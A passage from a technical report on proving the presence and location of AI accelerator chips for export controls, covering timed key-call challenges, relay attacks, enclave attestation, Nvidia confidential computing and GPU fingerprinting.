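PoET still exists, but without the hardware evidence. It always had a second version that ran without SGX and tolerated crashed nodes but not dishonest ones, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (2018). An experimental successor, LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Proof of Elapsed Time 2*, kept the enclave but avoided SGX's clock and counters. In early 2024, Sawtooth's maintainers asked Hyperledger to archive the project and moved development to the Splinter community, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Blockchain Pioneers*. Splinter's *Sawtooth PoET* uses no trusted hardware and describes an SGX version as still in development.

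### Counting useful instructions

Zhang and colleagues designed resource-efficient mining (REM) to replace waiting with work. Miners run useful programs, such as protein-folding simulations, inside SGX enclaves. Each instruction counts as a lottery ticket with a chance d of winning, so a task of n instructions wins with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The enclave runs a task for, say, 10 seconds, counts the instructions and makes one random draw with that probability. If the task wins, the enclave signs a certificate for the new block.

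The hard part is counting instructions when the miner controls the operating system and chooses the program. Processors already count the clock cycles they use, which would be a better measure of effort, but the operating system can change those counters. They also keep running while an enclave is paused, so several enclaves could claim the same cycles. REM therefore makes the program count for itself:

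1. A tool sets aside one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the processor) as the counter.
2. The tool divides the program into blocks of instructions that contain no jumps. At the start of each block, it inserts an instruction that adds the block's length to the counter. If the addition came at the end, a cheat could jump into the middle of a block and get credit for the whole of it.
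3. The program must not be able to rewrite its own code, since it could then remove the counting.
4. Only one thread (a separate line of execution) may run. When the processor interrupts a thread, it saves the registers in memory, where a second thread could change the count.

The design also has to stop the program from jumping into the middle of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues left this protection out of their prototype because existing tools provide it.

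The other nodes can't inspect every miner's program to confirm that it follows these rules, so a second enclave program, the compliance checker, does it for them. Everyone knows the checker's hash in advance. It examines the miner's program and signs a statement that the program counts correctly, which the miner attaches to the block. Both signatures must come from the same chip. Otherwise, somebody who had broken one chip could use it to approve programs that miscount on all the others.

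The counting adds little running time. Zhang and colleagues timed four programs on a desktop Intel processor and found that they took 5.8% to 14.4% longer under REM than normally. The enclave itself added less than 1% to the three programs that spent nearly all their time computing. The 14.4% was for a short machine-learning task, where entering the enclave took up a larger share of the running time.

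Zhang and colleagues also assume that a well-funded attacker will break some chips, extract their attestation keys and sign whatever they like. In the basic version of PoET, an attacker with one broken chip could win every round. REM limits the damage with linkable signatures, which stop an attacker from passing one chip off as many. It also caps each chip's blocks at the number the fastest honest processor could plausibly produce in the same time. In a 60-day simulation in which that processor averaged one block an hour, a broken chip started with a 27% advantage over it. The advantage fell below 10% within 55 blocks, and its calculated long-term limit was 0.6%. In the long run, the cap also rejected about 0.6% of honest blocks.

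These figures compare the broken chip with the fastest honest one. An old, slow broken chip gains much more, because it can be credited with the output of the best processor on the market. A similar cap on AI chips would prevent one accelerator from being credited with the work of ten, but an accelerator that no longer works could still use a stolen key to get credit for the output of a working one.

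A fixed challenge needs no instruction counter, because the verifier chose the program and already knows how many operations it contains. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, for instance, takes about 1.1 trillion additions and multiplications. The verifier can measure how fast the chip did them with its own clock. REM's method becomes useful if a verifier wants to use the owner's normal work as the test, so that the accelerator doesn't have to stop training a model. The program could then add to a counter once per matrix multiplication, with little overhead.

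### Putting the compute engine inside

REM runs both its enclave and the work on an ordinary processor. On an AI server, the obvious design would again let another machine do the work. It puts the test program in an enclave on the host processor, and the program sends the matrix calculations to the accelerator. They leave the enclave through a driver that the owner controls, and the driver can send them to an accelerator abroad. The enclave receives the right answer and signs it, so the approved program can produce a genuine signature even if the local accelerator is missing.

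The attested region therefore has to include the compute engine. A test could then work like this:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge c and starts its clock.
2. The root of trust shuts the host out of the compute engine, loads the test program and hashes it.
3. The program uses c to fill the memory with data, then does the heavy calculation on that data and hashes the result.
4. The hardware passes the program's hash, c and the hash of the result to the root of trust over a connection that no other software can use. The root of trust signs all three with the identity key.
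5. The verifier checks the signature and the time.

The program must also measure the chip's resources by using them. The owner can make the driver report any amount of memory, so the program has to write to all of the accelerator's memory and read it back. Even this can fail if the host controls the tables that translate the program's memory addresses into physical ones, because the owner could redirect some addresses to cheaper memory elsewhere in the server. The hardware has to protect those tables as well as the program. An accelerator's own readings of its speed and activity are useful evidence only if the owner cannot change them, which is why REM avoids the processor's cycle counters.

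A designer who can't put everything on one chip can connect two attested parts. The enclave on the host processor checks the accelerator's attestation, sets up an encrypted connection to it, and includes the accelerator's identity in the statement it signs. Nvidia's confidential computing mode is the nearest existing product. This stops the owner from substituting an unknown machine, but the owner can still relay the encrypted messages over a long distance. The signed statement would then be true even though the processor is at the declared site and the accelerator is somewhere else. To locate the accelerator, the verifier has to time replies signed with the accelerator's own key, not the host processor's.

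A single signature also provides no backup defence. If a firmware bug lets the owner's software get its own messages signed, with the approved program's hash attached, the proxy attack works again in full. Running a loop of key calls inside the attested program would limit the damage. On a root of trust as fast as Caliptra, 1,000 calls add a few seconds at most, which seems worthwhile for a defence that doesn't rely on perfect firmware.

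### Tying an enclave to a particular machine

Cloud computing has a version of the same problem. Customers increasingly run sensitive work in confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold an operating system. Their attestations show which code is running on which type of processor, but not where the processor is. Location matters because the manufacturers' security guarantees exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that tap the connection between processor and memory for less than $1,000. Some have extracted SGX attestation keys, and they also affect TDX, Intel's newer system for confidential virtual machines. Customers would therefore like proof that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre.

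Rezabek and colleagues' design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines two signed statements. Intel's hardware signs one about the virtual machine, and a TPM certified by the cloud provider signs the other about the server. Requesting both with the same fresh number does not prove that they come from the same machine. An attacker could run the virtual machine in the basement, rent a genuine cloud server, and combine the Intel statement from the first with the TPM statement from the second. The researchers call this a "mix-and-match" proxy attack.

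For customers who rent a whole server and install their own software on it, DCEA links the statements in four steps, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* sets out (Flashbots is the blockchain company behind much of the research):

1. When the server starts, Intel's hardware records hashes of the firmware, the host's operating system and other low-level software in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match an approved list. The provider's certificate shows that the TPM belongs to one of its servers.
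3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own statement, which Intel's hardware then signs.
4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers and gets both statements back. It checks the signatures, the random numbers and the key's hash. It also compares the two records of how the virtual machine started, since both statements contain one.

The hash in step 3 shows which TPM key the virtual machine received, but the host delivers that key and could supply one from another server. Step 2 makes this harder because if the attacker changes the cloud server's host software to answer for a machine elsewhere, the recorded hashes change and the TPM key stops working. A verifier should therefore check that the approved host software serves only virtual machines on its own server. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that DCEA resists relaying, and Flashbots adds that time limits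 help expose long relays.

Intel has proposed a simpler scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. The cloud provider signs a list of its machines' identifiers, and each machine's attestation includes its identifier. The scheme provides no information about the host software, and it depends on good record-keeping. Flashbots points out that a stolen server keeps its identifier until somebody resets it, so it can pass as a cloud machine until the endorsement expires or the provider revokes it.

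For AI chips, the useful idea is to put a hash of one component's key inside another component's signed statement. An accelerator could include its server's TPM key in its own attestation, which would tie it to that server. DCEA also assumes that the data centre's operator won't tamper with the hardware and will issue honest certificates, because cheating would ruin its reputation. That assumption is harder to make under export controls, where the operator may be the suspect. An outside inspector could certify the TPMs instead, but a TPM is often a separate chip, and the operator could move it to another board after the inspector leaves.

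## Choosing the number of steps and the time limit

Every loop of key calls relies on the fact that messages cannot travel faster than light, which remains true even if an operator can move a TPM to another board. But a faster accelerator can make up some of the time lost to travel, and whether it makes up enough depends on how long each step takes.

### The condition for a single step

Suppose the genuine chip needs time w for the work in one step and time u for the key call, including the trip between the two circuits. An honest run of n steps takes

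honest time = n × (w + u)

In a proxied run, a substitute machine does the work in time w′. Every step also needs a round trip r between the key and the substitute, plus a transfer time b to feed the step's data into the line:

proxied time = n × (w′ + u + r + b)

The proxy is therefore late by n × (r + b − (w − w′)), so the number of steps only scales the delay per step. If a trip takes longer than the time the substitute saves on the work, more steps increase the delay until the verifier is sure to detect it. If the substitute saves more time than the trip takes, it finishes early, and more steps put it further ahead.

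Nobody knows how fast the best substitute will be, so the cautious assumption is that it needs no time at all. The test then rules out a helper only if each step's work takes less time than the trip. Permacoin met this condition, since reading and hashing took about 45 microseconds and the trip took 45 milliseconds. *VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) applied the same rule to a test in which a computer's main processor checks the firmware of its network card. The card needed 827 nanoseconds for each piece of work, and an exchange with a helper would have taken at least 1,152. Even a helper that computed instantly would have been 325 nanoseconds late, while honest response times had a standard deviation of 4 nanoseconds.

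A single long step lets the owner hide a much longer move. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to recognise a GPU without a key by making its circuits race for a shared counter and recording the order in which they reach it, which differs from chip to chip. One run takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200, so an owner who speeds it up by 1% gains 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km along a fibre. Tee and Happel warn that overclocking or noisy run times could hide a move.

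Adding steps reduces the effect of delays that occur only once, such as the trip between the verifier and the site. If that trip varies by 50 milliseconds, the time limit has to allow for it. Over 10 steps, this allowance gives a proxy 5 milliseconds per step, enough for a signal to travel 500 km and back. Over 10,000 steps, it gives 5 microseconds per step, enough for 500 metres and back. Random variation between steps also averages out over a long run.

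### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The challenge has 10,000 steps, each with 200 microseconds of work and a 50-microsecond key call. A root of trust like Caliptra can compute a MAC in that 50 microseconds, but not a signature. A round trip through fibre takes about 10 microseconds per kilometre, and the example allows 5 microseconds for a trip within one building.

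| Machine doing the work | Time per step (microseconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The chip with the key | 200 + 50 | 2.5 s |
| Equal accelerator, 500 km away | 200 + 50 + 5,000 | 52.5 s |
| Equal accelerator, same building | 200 + 50 + 5 | 2.55 s |
| Accelerator needing 10% less time, same building | 180 + 50 + 5 | 2.35 s |
| Accelerator twice as fast, 5 km away | 100 + 50 + 50 | 2.0 s |

The accelerator 500 km away takes 21 times as long as the honest chip, so any sensible limit excludes it. The equally fast machine in the same building is only 2% late, so a verifier could easily mistake it for an honest chip running warm. The faster one passes outright. An infinitely fast helper could pass from up to 20 km away.

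A pass therefore limits how far the compute engine can be from the key. It cannot show that they share a package, since a slightly faster machine in the next rack could also pass. Shorter steps tighten the limit. With 100 microseconds of work per step, the infinitely fast helper has to be within 10 km. But steps can only be shortened so far, because each piece of work has to be large enough to keep the whole accelerator busy.

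The formula also assumes that the key call takes as long for a cheating owner as for the honest chip. If a slow driver takes up most of the 50 microseconds, the owner can write a faster one and use the time saved to reach a more distant machine. Cutting the call to 10 microseconds would let that machine be another 4 km away. A designer should therefore measure the key call with the fastest software anyone can write for it.

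### Why latency matters more than bandwidth

The 2011 bandwidth formula counts only the transfer time b, which is tiny on a fast line. In each step of a chip test, a hash goes one way and a key output comes back, about 100 bytes in all. Sending that much takes 3.2 milliseconds over a 250 kbit/s radio but only 8 nanoseconds over a 100 Gbit/s line.

Older timing tests lose much of their margin on modern network links. The 1,152 nanoseconds in *VIPER* are the time needed to send two of the smallest packets at 1 Gbit/s. At 100 Gbit/s, sending them takes about 12 nanoseconds, so a helper that computed instantly could be up to 80 metres away and still beat the network card's 827 nanoseconds.

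Fink, Sherman and colleagues also relied on bandwidth in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2017). Their scheme aims to stop an impostor from replacing a public kiosk, such as a cash machine, and forwarding every security check to the genuine kiosk elsewhere. A smart card requests a series of signed reports from the kiosk's TPM and times the whole batch. From the noise in their measurements, they calculated that a relay could add at most 0.82 milliseconds without being detected. The relay would need a 14.8 Gbit/s line to move the required 1.5 megabytes in that time, and they expected anyone inspecting the kiosk to notice the cable.

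Nobody would notice one more cable in a data centre, and a 400 Gbit/s line can carry 1.5 megabytes in 30 microseconds. Latency still protects the test if each exchange has to wait for the previous one. Each batch in the experiments had 200 exchanges, so 0.82 milliseconds leaves about 4 microseconds of round-trip travel for each, enough for about 400 metres of fibre each way.

A designer could try to restore the bandwidth barrier by making the root of trust read each step's whole result instead of a hash. To add 200 microseconds per step on a 400 Gbit/s line, the root of trust would have to read 10 megabytes each time. At the hashing speed *ExclaveFL* measured, processing that much data would take about 7 milliseconds, many times as long as the work itself. The owner could also cancel the added delay by buying a second line.

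As with pings, the verifier should assume a direct private line when calculating r. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours. In an example from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a packet from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. A radio link, which carries signals at the full speed of light, would increase every distance in the worked example by half.

### How much honest chips differ

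The time limit has to let honest chips pass even though they vary in speed. *PRISM* (2025) measured more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production use and found differences of 1.64% to 14.04% between chips on matrix multiplication. On a single typical GPU, repeated runs of small test programs varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. Much of the variation comes from each GPU adjusting its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits.

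Adding steps doesn't average out the slowness of a chip that is always slow. If the time limit in the example has to allow for a chip whose work takes 14% longer than usual, it rises from 2.5 to 2.78 seconds. A typical accelerator then has 28 microseconds per step for signals to travel, so it could be almost 3 km from the key. An accelerator that does the work in 10% less time could be almost 5 km away.

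Giving each chip its own time limit avoids most of this. In tests with language models, *GEM* (2026) found that the same GPUs were slowest and fastest however heavy the load. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes a GPU's relative speed as consistent over time. The manufacturer or the verifier should measure each chip's baseline speed before it ships, because an owner who measured it could run the chip slowly on purpose to get a longer limit.

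Fixing the clock speed also reduces timing differences between chips, but doesn't eliminate them. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports differences between four Nvidia A100s running identical matrix calculations with their clocks fixed at the same frequency. The slowest GPU did the same work but had more idle cycles and brief drops in frequency. Lower clock speeds reduced the differences most, but slowed training by up to 14%. That slowdown would be acceptable in a test lasting a few seconds, but it would also make cheating easier for the owner, because a substitute can run at full speed. In the example, a 14% longer work time would give the substitute another 28 microseconds for signal travel.

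The amount of variation also depends on the work. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* reports that GPUs differ more on programs that compute more intensively, which are also the ones that test an accelerator best. Carefully written code can be much steadier. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) built a timed checksum for the A100 from hand-arranged machine instructions that used 99% of the GPU's peak speed. Over 100 runs, it took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds, or about 0.2%. Adding one instruction to the loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above their limit of 0.4964.

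They set that limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and expected about 0.5% of honest runs to miss it. A verifier testing 10,000 chips a day would therefore get about 50 false alarms a day. Acting only after two misses in a row would reduce this to about one every four days if misses are independent, but a chip with a failing fan would probably miss twice. Retesting would help a distant proxy little, because a machine that needs 52 seconds will not finish in 2.5 seconds by luck.

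A lower limit is less useful. An answer after 2.35 seconds would be suspicious from a chip that normally takes 2.5, but the owner can wait 0.15 seconds before sending it. Choosing work that other hardware cannot do much faster helps more. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes running many long chains of squarings side by side on the GPU, with their size and length adjusted to put processors and special-purpose chips at a disadvantage. This keeps w − w′ small against other types of machine, but not against the next generation of GPU, so the verifier has to revisit the time limit whenever a faster accelerator comes onto the market.

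### One accelerator answering for several keys

An owner may want to keep one accelerator at the site and use it to answer for many stripped boards. Smugglers have reportedly done something similar. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. Such replicas could also answer pings if they contained working roots of trust.

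Challenging all the boards at once stops a single accelerator from answering for each of them in turn. Li et al. and Ivanov et al. faced a smaller version of this problem, in which a fast device inside a computer could compute the answers for a slow one. Both propose checking the fastest device first and keeping it busy until the last one has passed. For 10,000 accelerators, a simultaneous 2.5-second test uses about seven accelerator-hours. Neighbouring sites close enough to help (within 20 km in the example) also need to take part.

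Even when challenges are simultaneous, the compute engine's idle time during key calls makes it easier for one accelerator to answer for two identities. In the example, the engine waits for 50 of every 250 microseconds, or 20% of the time, and could work on a second identity's chain while it waits. The two chains together need 400 microseconds of work in every 250, so the same accelerator would miss the deadline, but one 1.6 times as fast could meet it. Without the idle time, the accelerator would have to be twice as fast.

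Several equally fast accelerators can share the time their engines would otherwise spend idle. Suppose five chains start 50 microseconds apart. At any moment, one is waiting for its key and four need an engine, so four accelerators can do the work for five keys, with a small delay for moving data between them. The owner could remove every fifth accelerator. The problem is much worse when key calls are slow. With Caliptra's 2.3-millisecond signatures, the engine would be idle 92% of the time, and one accelerator could serve 12 keys.

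Making each chain depend on enough data to fill the accelerator's memory would prevent most sharing, because a second chain would not fit and no chain could move quickly to another machine. Shortening each key call to 5 microseconds would also help, because the engine in the example would then be idle only 2.4% of the time.

### Interleaved chains

A designer who cannot speed up the key call might fill the idle time with a second chain that uses the same key. While one chain waits for its key output, the engine works on the other. This keeps the engine fully occupied, so a machine must be twice as fast to serve another identity at the same time.

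Alternating between two chains loosens the bound on distance. Each chain takes a step only every 400 microseconds, since the engine has to do 200 microseconds of work for each. Chain A's key call needs 50 microseconds but has 200 available while the engine works on B. An equally fast machine elsewhere can use the other 150 for travel, so it can be about 15 km away without losing any time. An infinitely fast machine spends time only on the key call, which leaves 350 of the 400 microseconds for travel, so it can be about 35 km away.

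Shorter pieces of work remove most of this slack.

| Design (50-microsecond key call) | Engine idle | Hidden distance, equal machine | Hidden distance, infinitely fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, 200 microseconds of work | 20% | 0 km | 20 km |
| Two chains, 200 microseconds of work | 0% | 15 km | 35 km |
| Two chains, 50 microseconds of work | 0% | 0 km | 5 km |

In the last design, the work on one chain takes exactly as long as the key call for the other, so neither has to wait for the other, and an equally fast machine elsewhere has no spare time to exchange messages with the chip. A real design would need a little slack for late key calls, and the work might be too small to keep a large accelerator busy.

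Li and colleagues faced the same trade-off. To keep the network card busy, they sent each new challenge before the card had returned the previous result. The two processors stayed synchronized only after the researchers doubled the work per challenge, which made it longer than the fastest conceivable proxy's 1,152 nanoseconds. The test could still detect the proxy they had built, but it could no longer rule out the fastest conceivable one.

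### Trial runs before relying on a limit

Calculated limits depend on estimates of every term in the formula, so a verifier should test them by running the challenge honestly and then trying to cheat.

The honest runs should cover many chips, hot and cold, new and worn, and at different network distances from the verifier. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues made such runs for a timed software check on 31 identical desktop PCs. They set limits three standard deviations either side of each PC's mean time, then applied each PC's limits to the others. No PC fell outside them more than twice in a row, which suggests raising an alarm at the third consecutive miss. They also placed two PCs between one and ten network links from the server to measure how much time the network added.

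If the root of trust times the test with its own clock, that clock needs trials too. Kovah and colleagues found that TPMs of the same model counted different numbers of ticks for the same calculation, so each needed its own baseline. One TPM that they had used heavily gave erratic times, and they suspected it had worn out. A test with thousands of key calls should include a check for wear.

Next, the verifier should build a proxy and place the substitute in the same rack, then elsewhere in the same building, and then at increasing distances until the test detects the proxy. When Kovah and colleagues forwarded the check to an equivalent PC on the same local network, the average time rose from 109,897 to 111,455 microseconds. This increase of about 1.6 milliseconds was too small for the TPM's clock to measure.

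Catching a proxy built for a trial is weak evidence that the time limit would catch a faster one. In *VIPER*, honest exchanges took 2.2 microseconds. The proxy that Li and colleagues built took 43.7 microseconds, but the best possible proxy on the same hardware would have taken about 2.5. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether their attack was the best available. The verifier should therefore base the limit on the calculated minimum time for a proxy, and use the trial to find delays or shortcuts that the calculation missed.

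The proxy trial also needs a substitute that is faster than the machine being checked. When Kovah and colleagues let an older laptop forward the check to a desktop PC, the average time was 111,320 microseconds, 13% less than the 128,282 microseconds the laptop took honestly. For an AI chip, the substitute should be the fastest accelerator on the market, overclocked and running the best code available. The verifier should repeat the trial with each new generation of accelerators.

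Finally, the verifier should test whether several keys can share accelerators and still answer on time. It can attach two roots of trust to one accelerator, then five roots of trust to four accelerators, and challenge all the keys at once. The engineers running the trial should be free to rewrite the driver, reorder the work and move chains between machines, as a dishonest owner would. If every key still answers on time, the verifier needs to shorten the key calls or make each chain use more memory before relying on the time limit.

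## Fitting the scheme to the accelerators now in use

A verifier can run these challenges only on a chip that lets a computation use its identity key. Nvidia's data-centre chips already have most of the parts: an identity key on the same silicon as the compute engine, a processor that protects the key, and fast encryption circuits for data going to and from memory. Nvidia built these for confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine it runs on. Its public documents don't describe a way for a program on the compute engine to use the key.

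### Where the identity key sits

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) outlines the system but leaves out most of the internal detail. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, the next generation, includes the B200. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs some of the missing detail by intercepting messages between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

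Besides the fused identity key, each chip has three small processors that handle security:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signatures on other firmware.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees session keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) produces attestation reports and, according to the IBM and Ohio State researchers, is the only part of the chip that can read the identity key.

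The evidence conflicts on which processor signs. The researchers base their account of SEC2 on the patents, but in a 2023 talk Nvidia attributed signing to the FSP. A user's question on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the driver requesting signed measurements from the GSP. All three processors are inside the chip, so which one signs hardly affects the key's secrecy, but it does affect the speed of a loop of key calls. None of these accounts gives a signing time.

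The IBM and Ohio State study tested only Hopper. For Blackwell, it found signs in the driver code that SEC2 has taken over some of the FSP's work. The next generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the links between them, but does not describe the key storage in each GPU. A domain that large could make it easier for one GPU to do another's work, so a verifier should probably test all 72 at once.

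### What the key will sign

The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key derived from its identity key, rather than with the identity key itself. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Each report has 64 records containing hashes of components such as firmware and settings, along with the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

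The report doesn't cover the program running on the compute engine, so a genuine report can accompany any computation. In the documented procedure, the driver on the host requests the report. Neither the white paper nor the IBM and Ohio State study describes a way for code on the compute engine to trigger a signature. In confidential mode, the hardware confines the compute engine to a protected region of GPU memory, so a program there could not simply write a request into the host's memory.

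Host software could request a signed attestation report on the chip's behalf. Each request includes a nonce, a number that is meant to be random and shows that the report is fresh. The host could use a hash of the last step's result as the nonce, then feed the report's signature into the next step. This is an inference, not a use that Nvidia documents, but it should produce a working loop on an H100.

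The loop would probably be too slow to be much use. Suppose a report takes 100 milliseconds and the work in each step takes 1 millisecond. The compute engine would then be idle 99% of the time, and one accelerator could serve about a hundred keys. A helper 100 km away would add only 1% to the time each step takes, and ordinary variation in the reporting time could hide that delay.

Nvidia's other products have similarly narrow interfaces. For its network devices, Nvidia (2025) lists eight commands under SPDM, the standard its GPUs also use to identify themselves. Only two, CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS, return signatures.

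### Session keys

Session keys are a faster alternative to signatures. When a protected virtual machine starts using a GPU, its driver and the GSP perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both sides the same secret without sending it over the connection. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret.

| Engine | Session keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Driver commands, small memory transfers and fault reports |
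| SEC2 | 6 | Signed commands, data sent to SEC2 and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data entering and leaving GPU memory |

The compute engine gets none of these keys. The copy engines decrypt data before the compute engine uses it and encrypt the results on their way out. They use AES-GCM, an encryption method that also produces a MAC for each message. This is close to what a key call requires.

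The driver has a copy of every session key, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, fetches some of them for its own use inside the virtual machine. A chip owner who controls the virtual machine's software can copy the keys and send them to an accelerator abroad. The owner is likely to have that control in an export check, where the machine's owner may also be its only user. Session keys therefore help only if the verifier has approved the software and the processor attests that it is running.

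### SAGE and the work between key calls

The work between key calls has to keep the whole GPU busy, however the chip makes those calls. SAGE, the timed checksum by Ivanov and colleagues, is good evidence that this is possible, since it ran an A100 at 99% of its peak speed for 0.494 seconds and could detect a single added instruction. The A100 is one generation older than Hopper and has no confidential computing.

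The main difficulty is keeping the GPU's cores busy while they wait for memory. A read takes about 250 to 500 clock cycles, which an owner could use for other work. SAGE fills that time with shifts and additions that alternate between two arithmetic pipelines. It also runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 cores (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors) and uses every register. Nvidia doesn't publish the instruction format, so the researchers had to work it out. Their version ran about 230% faster than the same code from Nvidia's assembler.

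The checksum runs at 99% of the rate at which the GPU's ordinary cores can issue instructions, but it only does integer arithmetic on half a megabyte of data. It doesn't use the tensor cores, the matrix units that do most AI calculations, and it doesn't fill the memory. A GPU with broken tensor cores and most of its memory missing could presumably still pass.

The 99% version also leaves out one of SAGE's defences, code that rewrites itself as it runs. This defence makes it harder for an attacker to run altered code while calculating the checksum from a clean copy. Adding it reduced the speed to 75% of the peak, because the cores had to wait for new instructions. A verifier who only wants to know whether the hardware is there may not need it.

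Checking the answer on a CPU takes much longer than producing it on the GPU. A server with two AMD processors needed 21.6 seconds, 44 times as long as the GPU, and an Intel system needed 102 seconds. To check one run a day from each of 10,000 chips, a verifier would need three of the AMD servers or about 12 of the Intel systems. With an A100 of its own, it could repeat all 10,000 runs in about 82 minutes.

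SAGE has no device key, so any A100 running at the same speed would pass. Its verifier is an enclave on the host processor in the same machine, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay to detect a GPU on another host, and suggest adjusting the checksum's length so that the delay stands out. At their published settings, the time limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average running time. A signal can travel 230 km through fibre and back in that time, so an equally fast A100 at that distance could answer in time.

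A designer could add a key to SAGE by splitting the checksum into steps. Each of its 100,000 loop iterations takes about 5 microseconds, so a key call every 40 iterations would give 2,500 steps of about 200 microseconds each. This is a design inference and would need testing. SAGE combines the results from all 108 cores once, at the end, but the new version would have to combine them before every key call. It would also leave the cores idle during each call, which SAGE was carefully designed to avoid.

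Later work has addressed some of the other gaps. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* assumes that the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. Its challenges include matrix multiplications on the tensor cores, which take much less computation to check than SAGE's checksum. To check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. With exact arithmetic and random vectors of zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, and all five of the paper's checks at most about 3% of the time. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, five checks require about 1/550 as much arithmetic as the multiplication itself. GPUs round their results, so a real check has to allow small differences.

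The paper's scheme also tests whether the memory is present. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, without warning, asks for a hash that requires many scattered reads. If the owner has moved the data to the host's memory, the answer takes longer. The scheme can identify the model of GPU from its rounding errors but cannot distinguish two chips of the same model. It accepts answers from an identical GPU elsewhere, but an export check cannot accept them.

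*WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for programs split between a host processor and a GPU. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its instructions. This record could show which code ran, information that Nvidia's attestation reports lack, but it would still need a signature from a key that the owner cannot copy.

### Using the compute engine as its own key

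If a verifier could tell chips of the same model apart by their manufacturing differences, the compute engine would in effect be its own identity key. Nobody could then remove the accelerator from its board and send it abroad without the key. Two studies from 2026 measure such differences with ordinary GPU programs, which require no change to the chip.

Tee and Happel fingerprint a chip by having one thread in each core race for a shared counter. A seed from the verifier sets which thread races and how long it waits first, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. They rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. They registered the fingerprints from eight runs per chip and seed, then tried to identify the chip from the other two. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match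 from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

That is encouraging for a first test, but finding the closest of 24 known chips is easier than rejecting an unknown one. A smuggler's substitute would also have a closest match in the register, so the verifier needs a cut-off for how different two fingerprints can be. The study found that fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so a stricter cut-off would catch more substitutes but also reject more genuine chips.

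In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) instead measure how long each core takes to read different parts of memory. Cores farther from the data take longer, so the measurements form a map of delays. They tested the method on a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The maps distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of cores.

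In a companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) distinguished two L40s every time. The chips' average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but individual cores differed by up to 37.7 cycles. Two chips are too few to show that every L40 has a unique map. Some of the difference may come from which cores Nvidia disabled, since an L40 uses 142 of the 144 on its die. If so, chips with the same two cores disabled might look more alike.

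| Test | Race fingerprint (Tee and Happel) | Delay map (Alpay and Alpay) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old answer | Fails if each seed is new and unpredictable | Works, because the map stays the same |
| Simulating the chip | Untested | Probably easy once the owner has measured the map |
| Ageing | Untested | Stable for six hours, untested over years |
| Owner controls the reporting software | Safe only if the owner cannot simulate the chip in time | Unsafe, because the software can send a stored map |

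Tee and Happel's seeds prevent an owner from replaying old answers, but the verifier has to record every answer before the chip is sold. At eight registered runs per seed, recording enough answers for five years of daily tests would take almost 12 hours per chip. The delay map has no such seed, so an owner could measure the genuine chip once and later calculate valid-looking certificates from the stored data. The certificate includes hashes of the measuring program and of the results, but these don't prove that the program ran.

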